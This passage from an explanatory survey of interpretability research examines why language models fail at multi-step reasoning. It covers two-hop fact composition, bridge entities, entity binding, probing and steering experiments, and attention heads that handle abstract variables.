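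Attention patterns are inconclusive too. *Lost in the Noise* reports that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, attended much more to distracting text when its answers were wrong. But a model that was already going to use the five small eggs would also have to look back at the sentence about them, so the extra attention may not have caused the errors.

A better test would examine how the model represents the irrelevant quantity before layer 22. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish eggs Janet still has from eggs she has eaten, broken or given away, and then apply it to the five small ones. If the probe classified them as eggs she still has but the model subtracted them anyway, the fault would more likely be in how the model chooses operations. If the probe classified them as gone, researchers could replace the activity for those eggs with activity from eggs she had kept. A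 model with a sound rule for choosing operations should then stop subtracting them, even though the prompt had not changed.

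## Two known facts that a model cannot combine

In the problems so far, the prompt supplied every number the model needed. Many ordinary questions also require facts from the model's training. A model can learn both facts that a question requires and still fail to combine them.

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, the bridge entity. A model that writes out its working can name Lennon and then recall his spouse, but one that answers immediately has to identify Lennon and then retrieve his spouse within its layers, much as it has to carry an intermediate result in chained arithmetic.

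### Right answers without the bridge

A model can also answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying Lennon. Text about "Imagine" often mentions Ono, so training may have created a direct association between the song and her name. A similar shortcut works for the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The United States hosted the Games that year, 1984, but Johansson is also American, so a model that ignores the year and names her country will still be right.

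Pan and colleagues summarise experiments in which Sohee Yang's group tried to separate answers that combine two facts from answers that rely on a direct association. When models combined both facts, their internal activity contained a representation of the bridge entity. When a question offered a direct association, the models skipped the bridge entity. Removing the direct associations cut performance by nearly a factor of three. Most of the apparent ability therefore came from a shortcut, though the remaining performance still needs an explanation.

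The two routes can exist in the same model. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found genuine two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Balesni and colleagues also point out that it is hard to search a whole training corpus for documents that mention both the first and last items. With real facts, some doubt therefore always remains about whether a model memorised the answer.

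### A model trained on invented facts

Invented facts remove that doubt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch in a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which made 40,000 facts. A two-hop question gives the model $e_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the model has to supply $e_3$:

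$$e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_2 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_3.$$

In the earlier example, $e_1$ is "Imagine", $r_1$ is "performer", $e_2$ is Lennon, $r_2$ is "spouse" and $e_3$ is Ono.

The model saw all 40,000 facts on their own during training. The researchers also used 38,000 of them, the "combined" facts in the table below, to build 273,600 two-hop training examples. The other 2,000, the "isolated" facts, never appeared in a two-hop training example. All the test questions used new pairings of facts.

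| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | About 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

The model had learned all the individual facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the two failures. It also can't have memorised the answers to the questions it got right, because none of those pairings had appeared in training. Success depended on whether the second fact had appeared in training combinations.

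This four-way test comes from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), in which Ye, Yao and colleagues also showed that a fact's place in the combination matters. They left out training examples in which certain facts came second. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, but its performance on other questions didn't change, even when the same facts came first. For example, a model that had learned that Lennon's spouse was Ono, and had used that fact to begin a chain, would still fail when the fact had to end one.

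### How the model encodes the same entity in different contexts

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and found the bridge entity at the position of $r_1$ by layer 5. After that layer, the final answer began to appear at the position of $r_2$. They therefore treated the layer-5 activity at $r_1$ as the model's representation of the bridge entity, and asked whether it was the same when the model reached that entity in different ways.

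John Lennon performed "Imagine" and wrote the book *In His Own Write*. Suppose a researcher takes the activity that represents Lennon in a prompt about the book and puts it into the question about the song. If the model still answers "Ono", its later layers can use either representation of Lennon. Zhang and colleagues made such swaps between invented facts throughout training.

An unchanged answer could also mean that the model was ignoring the swapped activity. To check this, the researchers replaced that activity with random noise, which lowered accuracy. The right answer might also have already been present at $r_2$, so they replaced the activity there with activity from a question with a different answer.

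Early in training, few swaps preserved the answer. Swaps using activity from combined facts then succeeded more often, while accuracy rose on new pairings of those facts. Later, swaps using activity from isolated facts also succeeded more often, while accuracy rose on questions that began with an isolated fact. The model seems to have learned to represent an entity consistently, first across the facts it had been trained to combine and then across the rest.

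Ye and colleagues ran a more demanding swap, similar to the one with 20 stamps, in which they moved the bridge entity from one question into another with a different second relation. If Lennon replaces Shakespeare in a question about Shakespeare's birthplace, a model that applies the relation to whatever entity it receives should answer "Liverpool". These swaps worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of $r_1$, and hardly at all before the model began to generalise.

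Being able to read the bridge entity from the model's activity was a much poorer guide to whether the model could answer new two-hop questions. Even in the memorisation stage, the logit lens identified the entity 92 per cent of the time when it came from a combined fact, but the model could answer almost none of these questions.

Consistent representations do not guarantee a right answer either. Ye and colleagues found that in larger models and on three-hop questions, representations became consistent early but accuracy improved gradually. They conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also learn how to use the entity it has found. In the 8-layer model, consistency and accuracy may have improved together simply because the model was learning both skills at once.

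### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model processes "John Lennon, spouse", its lower layers retrieve Ono by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers first have to find Lennon, so the upper layers have to apply "spouse" to him. The upper layers are trained to do this for facts that appear in two-hop examples, but not for facts that appear only on their own.

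One test of this account asked how well a linear formula could predict the final activity at the relation from the activity in an earlier layer:

$$h_r^{L} \approx W h_r^{\ell},$$

where $L$ is the last layer, $\ell$ is an earlier one, and $W$ is a fixed matrix fitted to examples. For single facts, the formula was almost exact from layer 5 onwards. For two-hop questions it was much less accurate at layer 5, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to bring together the entity and the second relation.

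A good linear fit describes the change in activity but doesn't show which information the model needs, so the second test is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, stopping the relation from attending to the entity did serious damage in the lower layers but little in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, stopping the second relation from attending to the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8. The model therefore retrieves the same kind of fact in different layers, depending on its place in the question.

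Zhang and colleagues say the upper layers learned to map representations to outputs rather than to reason. That description is too broad, since the same layers apply relations correctly to combined facts. Also, no general rule could derive an isolated fact from the others, because the researchers assigned the facts at random. The upper layers can apply "spouse" to Lennon only if they have access to the fact that his spouse was Ono.

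### Delayed generalisation and duplicate facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already reached this conclusion in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Zhang and colleagues based their model's design on the 8-layer model from that paper, which fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new pairings of combined facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent, but it approached 100 per cent with around 50 times as much training. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking. Accuracy on pairings of isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

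Activation patching showed that the model changed its method during this delay. At first, it mostly linked the three items in a question directly to the answer. The connection from the bridge entity to the answer was very weak but grew much stronger as the model generalised. The model moved from a shortcut to a more general procedure, as did the model in Wu and colleagues' experiment on variables.

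Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. Suppose there are $N$ combined facts and $\phi$ two-hop training examples for each of them. Memorising everything takes

$$N_{\text{mem}} = N(1+\phi)$$

items. The two-hop procedure needs one copy of each fact in the lower layers and a second copy in the upper layers of those that come second, so

$$N_{\text{gen}} \le 2N.$$

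With Zhang and colleagues' 38,000 combined facts and a $\phi$ of 7.2, memorising requires storing 311,600 items, while the general procedure requires at most 76,000. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the method that stores less. As expected, Wang and colleagues' model generalised sooner when they raised $\phi$ or the penalty, while adding more data at the same $\phi$ made little difference.

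The same account explains why the model fails when the second hop needs an isolated fact. Copying these facts into the upper layers would not help with any training example, so the model doesn't do it. The first hop still works, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 contained the right bridge entity and second relation on the questions the model got wrong.

They also found that the model generalised to isolated facts when it had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people was older. It could do this because it retrieved both ages in the lower layers at the same time and only had to compare them in the upper ones. A general inability to use isolated facts would have harmed both tasks.

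### Training the upper layers and running layers twice

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, teaching them those facts should help. Zhang and colleagues took their fully trained model and trained layers 6 to 8 further. These layers received an entity and a relation as internal representations taken from two-hop examples, rather than as words, and learned to produce the right answer for each isolated fact. The researchers alternated this with ordinary training and added no new two-hop examples.

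Accuracy rose substantially on both test sets that the model had failed. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. The lower layers had evidently already been supplying usable bridge entities. But the upper layers had now learned the facts the tests required, so the experiment doesn't show that they learned a skill they could apply to other isolated facts.

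The other remedy was to make the upper four layers share the weights of the lower four, so that the model runs the same four layers twice. The first pass can find Lennon, and the second can look up his spouse in the same place as if the prompt had named him. Wang and colleagues had used a similar design in 2024 and also found that it allowed generalisation to isolated facts, though slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested weight sharing on all four kinds of question, with two model designs and both real and invented facts.

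| Model with repeated layers (% correct) | Both facts combined | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for the repeated-layer model, about 80 per cent when only the first fact was isolated and 60 per cent when both were. Deeper models did better, so the table's figures may come from one of them. A 4-layer version reached only about 10 per cent when both facts were isolated.

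Repeating the layers also made the model's representation of a bridge entity found in the first pass more like that of an entity named in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 of a two-hop question with its representation at layer 1 when the prompt named it directly. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.81 with repeated layers and almost exactly zero in the ordinary model. For the second relation, it was 0.85 with repeated layers and 0.31 in the ordinary model.

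The real facts came from Wikidata5M, a large database about people, places and other subjects. To get enough combinations, the researchers took 100 people with many links in the database and everything directly linked to them. They also limited how often any one answer could follow a given pair of relations, because a model could otherwise guess the answer from the relations alone.

This is a useful check that the remedy doesn't depend on random facts. But the selected facts had 7.2 two-hop training examples each, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite about 0.5 for a widely used set of real two-hop questions. They give no scores for an ordinary model on their own real facts. They do describe an experiment by other researchers in which an ordinary transformer trained on real facts failed when both facts were isolated.

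### Missing facts or the wrong form

Repeating the layers gives the second pass access to every fact the first pass can use, and it also pushes the bridge entity into the form in which the model stores those facts. Because both change at once, the repetition does not show whether the failure comes from storage or representation.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit without sharing weights. After each round of ordinary training, they also trained the upper four layers on all the single facts, feeding the words directly into those layers. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when only the second fact was isolated, so a separate copy of the facts was enough for those questions. But accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 6 when only the first fact was isolated, and reached only 4 when both were. Training the two halves entirely separately raised these last two figures to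 25 and 15 per cent. The upper layers need both the facts and bridge entities in a form that matches them.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an ordinary transformer to combine isolated facts by changing only the training text. They repeated each single fact with a placeholder token that moved it to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. The isolated facts still never appeared in combination during training, but the model eventually reached perfect accuracy on pairings of them.

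The method failed when the researchers moved only the isolated facts to the new format, and also when they removed the two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the combined facts link the two formats, so that the model learns to treat isolated facts in the same way. Their accuracy scores cannot confirm this hypothesis about the model's internal activity. The result does show that an ordinary transformer can combine isolated facts without repeated layers, at least in a small world of 200 entities.

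It also qualifies a more pessimistic result. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97 per cent of single facts but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-hop information, in various formats, about some of the people. At best, the main model correctly answered 76 per cent of new questions about those people, but never scored above 2 per cent on people it had seen only in single facts.

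In some of these experiments, the models also forgot many single facts about the second group, with accuracy as low as 37 per cent. In the most successful experiment, the model still recalled 82 per cent, so forgetting cannot explain the failure. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on combinations involving a person before it can combine facts about them. Venuto and Venuto found a counterexample in a simpler setting, and Karmim and colleagues did not test presenting single facts in the second-hop position.

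The small models thus fail partly because of how they store facts and partly because of how they represent them. Their procedure works for new pairings, so it is more general than a direct association, but its second half covers only the facts that training has made available in the upper layers, in a form that matches the bridge entity. Calling the whole procedure either a shortcut or an abstract rule would hide this difference between its two halves.

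### Two-hop questions in large models

Experiments on larger models suggest that storing two facts in the right layers is not enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts, such as who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models answered new two-hop questions well when they wrote out their reasoning, but only at chance level when they did not. If the order of storage were the only obstacle, accuracy should have been around 50 per cent, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time.

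The researchers also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed to combine them. They suggest that it learns to represent a spouse as an answer when completing the first fact and as a subject when starting the second, and that the two forms don't match. This is similar to the mismatch that repeated layers remove. But forcing the order also made the model somewhat worse at recalling single facts, which may have contributed to the failure.

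The models did better when the second fact was real. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked about that person. On average, it answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It could recall about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it answered roughly a third of the questions it could have. No document in its original training could have linked the invented person to the answer, so it cannot have memorised the association.

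Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it. Zhang and colleagues' test sets suggest a reason. Text on the internet may often refer to Scala indirectly before mentioning its creator, which would give the model practice in using that fact as the second step. The question would then pair a first fact the model had seen only in isolation with a second it had seen in combinations, and the small model could also handle such pairs. Two invented facts would correspond to the test set that the small model failed. Checking this would require measuring how often each real fact appeared in such combinations during training.

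Some large models also seem to identify the bridge entity too late. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which Biran and colleagues copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, within the same question, so that the model could use its earlier layers again. Venuto and Venuto report that this corrected the answers to up to 66 per cent of the questions the model had failed. Unlike most patches, it adds nothing from a successful run, so it is good evidence that many of these models had the second fact but identified the bridge entity too late to retrieve it.

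Zhang and colleagues' model is far simpler than these. Each entity is a single token, each fact has one wording, and nothing in the invented world makes one answer more plausible than another. Ye and colleagues describe their findings from such a world as preliminary guidance on large models, whose knowledge is much richer. The small models show how a transformer can know two facts without being able to combine them, but not how often this is why a deployed system fails.

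General training can also be slow to teach the skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years, so the models didn't have to recall any facts from training. None reliably beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest ordinary transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

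More capable models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports scores on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions join facts that rarely appear together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, because users can't turn its reasoning off.

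All these questions, like most of those in the later test of GPT-6 Astra, use real facts, many of which may have appeared as second hops in the models' training. The training text probably never links Tesla's age to radon, but it must contain many passages that arrive at the number 86 in different ways and then identify element 86 as radon.

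## Losing track of which value belongs to which item

Two-hop questions depend on facts from training, but a model can also lose track of facts stated in the prompt. For example, a prompt might read "Nadia has the stamps, Omar has the coins and Tunde has the shells. Who has the coins?" Nothing in training connects Omar with coins, so the model has to link the two while processing the prompt and use that link to answer the question. Errors of this kind also occur in practical work, as in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), where AI agents chose the correct tool for sending an email but picked the wrong Alex to send it to.

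The model could give a wrong answer about the coins for several reasons. It may never have formed the link. If it answers correctly once researchers supply the link, this favours the representation explanation. The link may instead be present but not determine the answer. That also fits the representation explanation if the link is too weakly encoded, but a shortcut that outweighs it would look much the same. Or the model may find the link through a cue, such as the order of the list, that works on short lists and fails on long ones. This comes closest to the shortcut explanation because the fault is in the procedure.

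### Labels, positions and pointers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for one person's city. They proposed that the model gives each name an abstract label, called a binding ID, and gives the matching country the same label. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's label. On this account the labels are vectors, which the model adds to its representation of each item:

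$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the name $e$, $f_A(a)$ represents the country $a$, and the two $b$ terms are the labels of the $k$-th pair.

If this is right, switching the labels should switch the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 samples and used it to switch the labels on the countries without changing the countries themselves. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Switching the labels on both names and countries brought it back to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same size had no effect.

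The labels also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, accuracy fell to about chance (33 per cent) when the researchers removed the labels. It rose to 71 per cent when they inserted labels from a different task, which asked about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent for labels from the original task. This is good evidence of an abstract rule, since the same labels work for both countries and colours. The rule isn't universal, because Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

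Their prompts had only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models retrieve items by position, by content and by direct pointer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If this activity encodes a position (the second pair), the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the word in the question (Ann), the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

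Models need pointers because each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the activity at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so a model asked who loves tea can't search for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follows it back to the name.

An answer of "pie" might also mean that the patch had copied the answer itself. To check, the researchers changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", which did not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried only a pointer, because the first prompt had no "cod" to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

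With 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many others fell on neighbouring groups, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. Content and pointers picked out single items and did more of the work there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

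$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, content and pointer select, the $w$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets how blurred the position cue is. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

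In an ordinary prompt, all the cues select the same item. When the researchers made two cues select the same item, Gemma-2-2B consistently answered with that item, so an imprecise position cue does not necessarily cause an error by itself. The risk is greater when several cues weaken together. With 10,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, the position cue almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the content cue weakened too. Because the filler preserves the prompt's meaning, this result suggests that a meaning-preserving perturbation can harm retrieval by degrading the signals that a workable procedure depends on, as the representation explanation predicts.

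### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for correct bindings inside models that had answered wrongly. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens and then asked for the action paired with one noun. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so no model could have learned the answer in training. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, whose accuracy ranged from 11 to 98 per cent.

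For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict the right action from the model's activations at the last token. They used separate prompts to train the probe, choose its layer and test it. The two most accurate models made too few mistakes to analyse. In the other 14, the probe predicted the right action for a median of 29 per cent of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing among the eight actions. The figure was 65 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 64 per cent for Pythia-1.4B, but 14 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 8 per cent for Pythia-410M.

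In most of these models, the probe failed to recover the right binding for most of the wrong answers. The right binding may have been present more often than the probe detected, because each probe was trained to identify 25 action words from at most 400 prompts, or about 16 per word. In a separate test, the researchers inserted the probe's reading into the prompt before the question, and DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 28 to 69 per cent. This increase would be hard to explain if the readings had been right as rarely as in the main experiment.

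A probe trained on labelled examples might learn to solve the task itself. The main control for this keeps the list of pairs fixed and changes only the noun in the question. A probe that detected which actions were in the prompt, or which came last, would make the same prediction for every noun and score 12.5 per cent. The probes averaged about 50 per cent and scored above 12.5 per cent in 15 of the 16 models. In a replication with four pairs, the probe predicted the new noun's action 73 to 87 per cent of the time and the old noun's action 10 to 13 per cent of the time.

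A linear probe is also too simple to do the lookup. It scores each action by adding up evidence, so if the model's activity only held the list and the noun separately, the probe couldn't use the noun to select from the list. The model must have done at least part of the lookup. Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report a probe trained on shuffled labels, but memorising training prompts would not have helped the probe on new pairings.

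These controls don't explain why the model didn't give the answer that the probe could read. The model may favour certain action words whatever the prompt, and the probe may learn to correct for this. Feng and Steinhardt adjusted their accuracy scores for such biases, whereas Ravulapalli and colleagues counted the action with the highest logit as the model's answer. An output bias would be a much less interesting fault than a failure to use bindings.

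### What steering repaired

The researchers then used the probe's reading to change the answer. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added this vector to the activity $h$ at the last token:

$$\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average activity for the action the model gave, $\mu_{\hat c}$ is the average for the action the probe read, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. The method doesn't use the right answer. On a version of the task with six pairs and 256 intervening tokens, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points. The table shows results for five of the models.

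| Model (per cent) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Same, random direction | Same, steering to the right answer | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 75 | 67 | 8 | 94 | 93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 76 | 63 | 3 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 47 | 29 | 6 | 54 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25 | 29 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89 | 90 | 52 | 18 | 100 | 94 |

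The random directions repaired far fewer answers, so the content of the vector matters. But that content is an action word, so steering inserts an answer without changing the link between noun and action. In Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers could make the model give the right answer almost every time, even when the probe had misread it. The repairs therefore show that the probe's reading was right more often than the model's answer, but not that the model had a sound lookup rule that needed only a clearer binding. A better test would be to strengthen or swap the labels that Feng and Steinhardt found, in prompts that the model fails, and check whether its answers change accordingly.

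Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output responded to small changes in the binding signal just as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The later layers could evidently detect the signal, so when the answer was wrong, the signal was probably too weak or something else outweighed it.

Some bindings did seem to be missing. When a later instruction overwrote a pairing, or a pairing applied only in one part of the prompt, the probe did little better than chance on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help, as accuracy was 22 per cent with the rule and 25 per cent without it. Word problems often require such updates, since the number bound to Nadia changes each time she buys or gives away stamps.

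### A position cue that fails on longer lists

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on a task where the position cue failed. Each prompt lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, assigns an item to each shape, then asks which item goes with red. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, the model scored 100 per cent on new lists of that length but averaged 37.2 per cent on longer ones.

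Patching, probes and blocked attention showed how the method worked. The model found the position of "red" in the first list and, separately, the position of each shape in that list. It then chose the item whose shape had the same position as "red". It never combined "red" and "circle". Longer lists required position numbers that the model had never learned to use.

Buzeta and colleagues call this a shortcut, which is fair with regard to length. In other respects it is an abstract rule. It works for any colours and shapes, and in any order because the researchers shuffled both lists in training. The place numbers serve much the same purpose as binding IDs. The model is like the one Lin and colleagues trained on equations in a fixed order, whose procedure was sound within a narrow class of problems.

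The researchers then replaced the first list with pictures of the shapes, in which a shape's location gave no information about the answer. When the model later returned to text, it scored 69.5 per cent on longer lists, although it had still seen no more than eight shapes at a time. It now copied the colour into the representation of the shape and matched items by content. Every image-trained run they analysed showed the same change.

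The evidence that the pictures caused the change is weaker. Pictures take up many token positions, so the researchers also gave the text-only model meaningless tokens between the pairs to accustom it to later positions. That alone raised its score to 57.5 per cent, and the remaining gap of 12 points is less than two standard errors. But the model still relied mainly on position, so extra length doesn't explain the new method. The image-trained model had also practised, in text, naming a shape from its colour and a colour from its shape. This exercise directly rewards linking the two, and the researchers report no results for a model that did the exercise without seeing the pictures.

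Larger models depend much less on position. Buzeta and colleagues report the ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval for three generations of Qwen. It was between 1.2 and 1.8 in the text-only versions and higher in each version trained on images, reaching 2.5 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL also scored 76.0 per cent on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6 for Qwen3. Buzeta and colleagues describe the text-only versions as relying on position, but ratios above 1 mean that these versions relied more on content.

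### Whether models lack a general way to bind

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that the transformer design, combined with training to predict the next token, prevents models from binding variables in general. They therefore lack "lifted reasoning", the ability to apply a rule to arbitrary items instead of memorised cases. In Zhang's account, a token's initial vector averages over every context the token appeared in, so "9.11" keeps its association with a date even where it should be a number. Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number". Zhang also argues that attention can only mix what is already in the prompt, so the feed-forward layers have to supply any new result, and training leads them to store patterns instead of computing it.

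Zhang cites other researchers' tests of how models handle relations. GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of a set of questions about celebrities, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33 per cent of the reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Leading models of 2024 often failed to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother (the answer is five). When asked whether one person is another's uncle, language models scored between 0 and 49 per cent, while a far smaller system designed for logic scored 85 per cent.

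The starting vector tells us little about binding, which happens in later layers. The labels that Feng and Steinhardt found are added to an item's content, so "France" can keep all its associations and still be linked to Alice. The limit on attention matters for arithmetic, where the answer may be a number that isn't in the prompt, but it doesn't matter for the question about the coins, because the answer, "Omar", is already there.

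The questions about celebrities test facts learned in training. When the prompt supplies the relation, models can retrieve it in both directions, and the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe explain how. The question about Alice requires the model to count Alice herself as a sister, so the model could fail even if it kept every binding intact. The uncle test is stronger evidence because the prompt included all the family relations, but it combines binding with several steps of inference.

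The claim that the architecture is to blame fits the evidence worst. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer that learned to follow variables through new programs almost perfectly. One of its attention heads carried out two different steps in the chain, as we would expect of a reusable operation. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that whether small networks developed binding IDs depended on the diversity of the training data, not on the architecture. With no change to its layers, the small model in the shapes experiment improved from 37.2 to 83.6 per cent on longer lists after training with both pictures and meaningless tokens.

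Zhang's claim about reliability is better supported. The methods researchers have found in language models work for arbitrary names and objects, but they become less reliable on long lists, after a lot of intervening text and when a value changes. A database could retrieve its record of Omar's coins just as easily after 10,000 words of filler.

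## Attention heads that work with abstract variables

To apply an abstract rule, a model must not only keep Omar linked to his coins but also work out which role matters and find the item that fills it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three groups of attention heads that together do this for simple patterns of repetition. They first studied Llama-3-70B and then, in an extended version of the paper, Llama-3.1-70B and 12 other open models.

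### Completing a pattern of random tokens

One prompt contains two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe" with the third item missing. The examples have the form A-B-A, so the answer is "ks". If they had the form A-B-B, it would be "ixe". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so the model can't rely on associations from training. Llama-3.1-70B completed 95 per cent of such patterns correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two tokens.

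The first group, in the early layers, turns tokens into roles. Yang and colleagues call these symbol abstraction heads. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with the earlier ones in the same example and attends to the one that matches. Its output is

$$\sum_p \alpha_p v_p,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the share of attention that position $p$ receives and $v_p$ is the information the head takes from there. In an ordinary copying head, $v_p$ would identify the token. In an abstraction head, it mainly reflects the token's position within the example. The output is therefore close to $v_1$ for any A-B-A example and $v_2$ for any A-B-B example, whatever the tokens are.

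Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the third item of each complete example and predict that an A comes next. Retrieval heads in the late layers then fetch the token that fills role A in the unfinished example, "ks".

Induction heads, a simpler kind that researchers already knew about, find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They wouldn't solve this task, because "ks" and "ixe" don't appear earlier in the prompt. The two kinds of head also seem to be different components, since a head's score as one kind was almost unrelated to its score as the other (a correlation of 0.11).

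### Separating roles from tokens

To show that the early heads carry roles rather than tokens, the researchers paired the prompt above with "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". Both prompts have the same third items and the same answer, "ks", but the second has the form A-B-B. The researchers copied a head's activity at the third items from the second prompt into the first. If the head carried only the tokens, nothing should change, but if it carried the roles, the model should treat the first prompt as A-B-B and favour "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

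They scored each head by how far the patch moved the model towards that answer:

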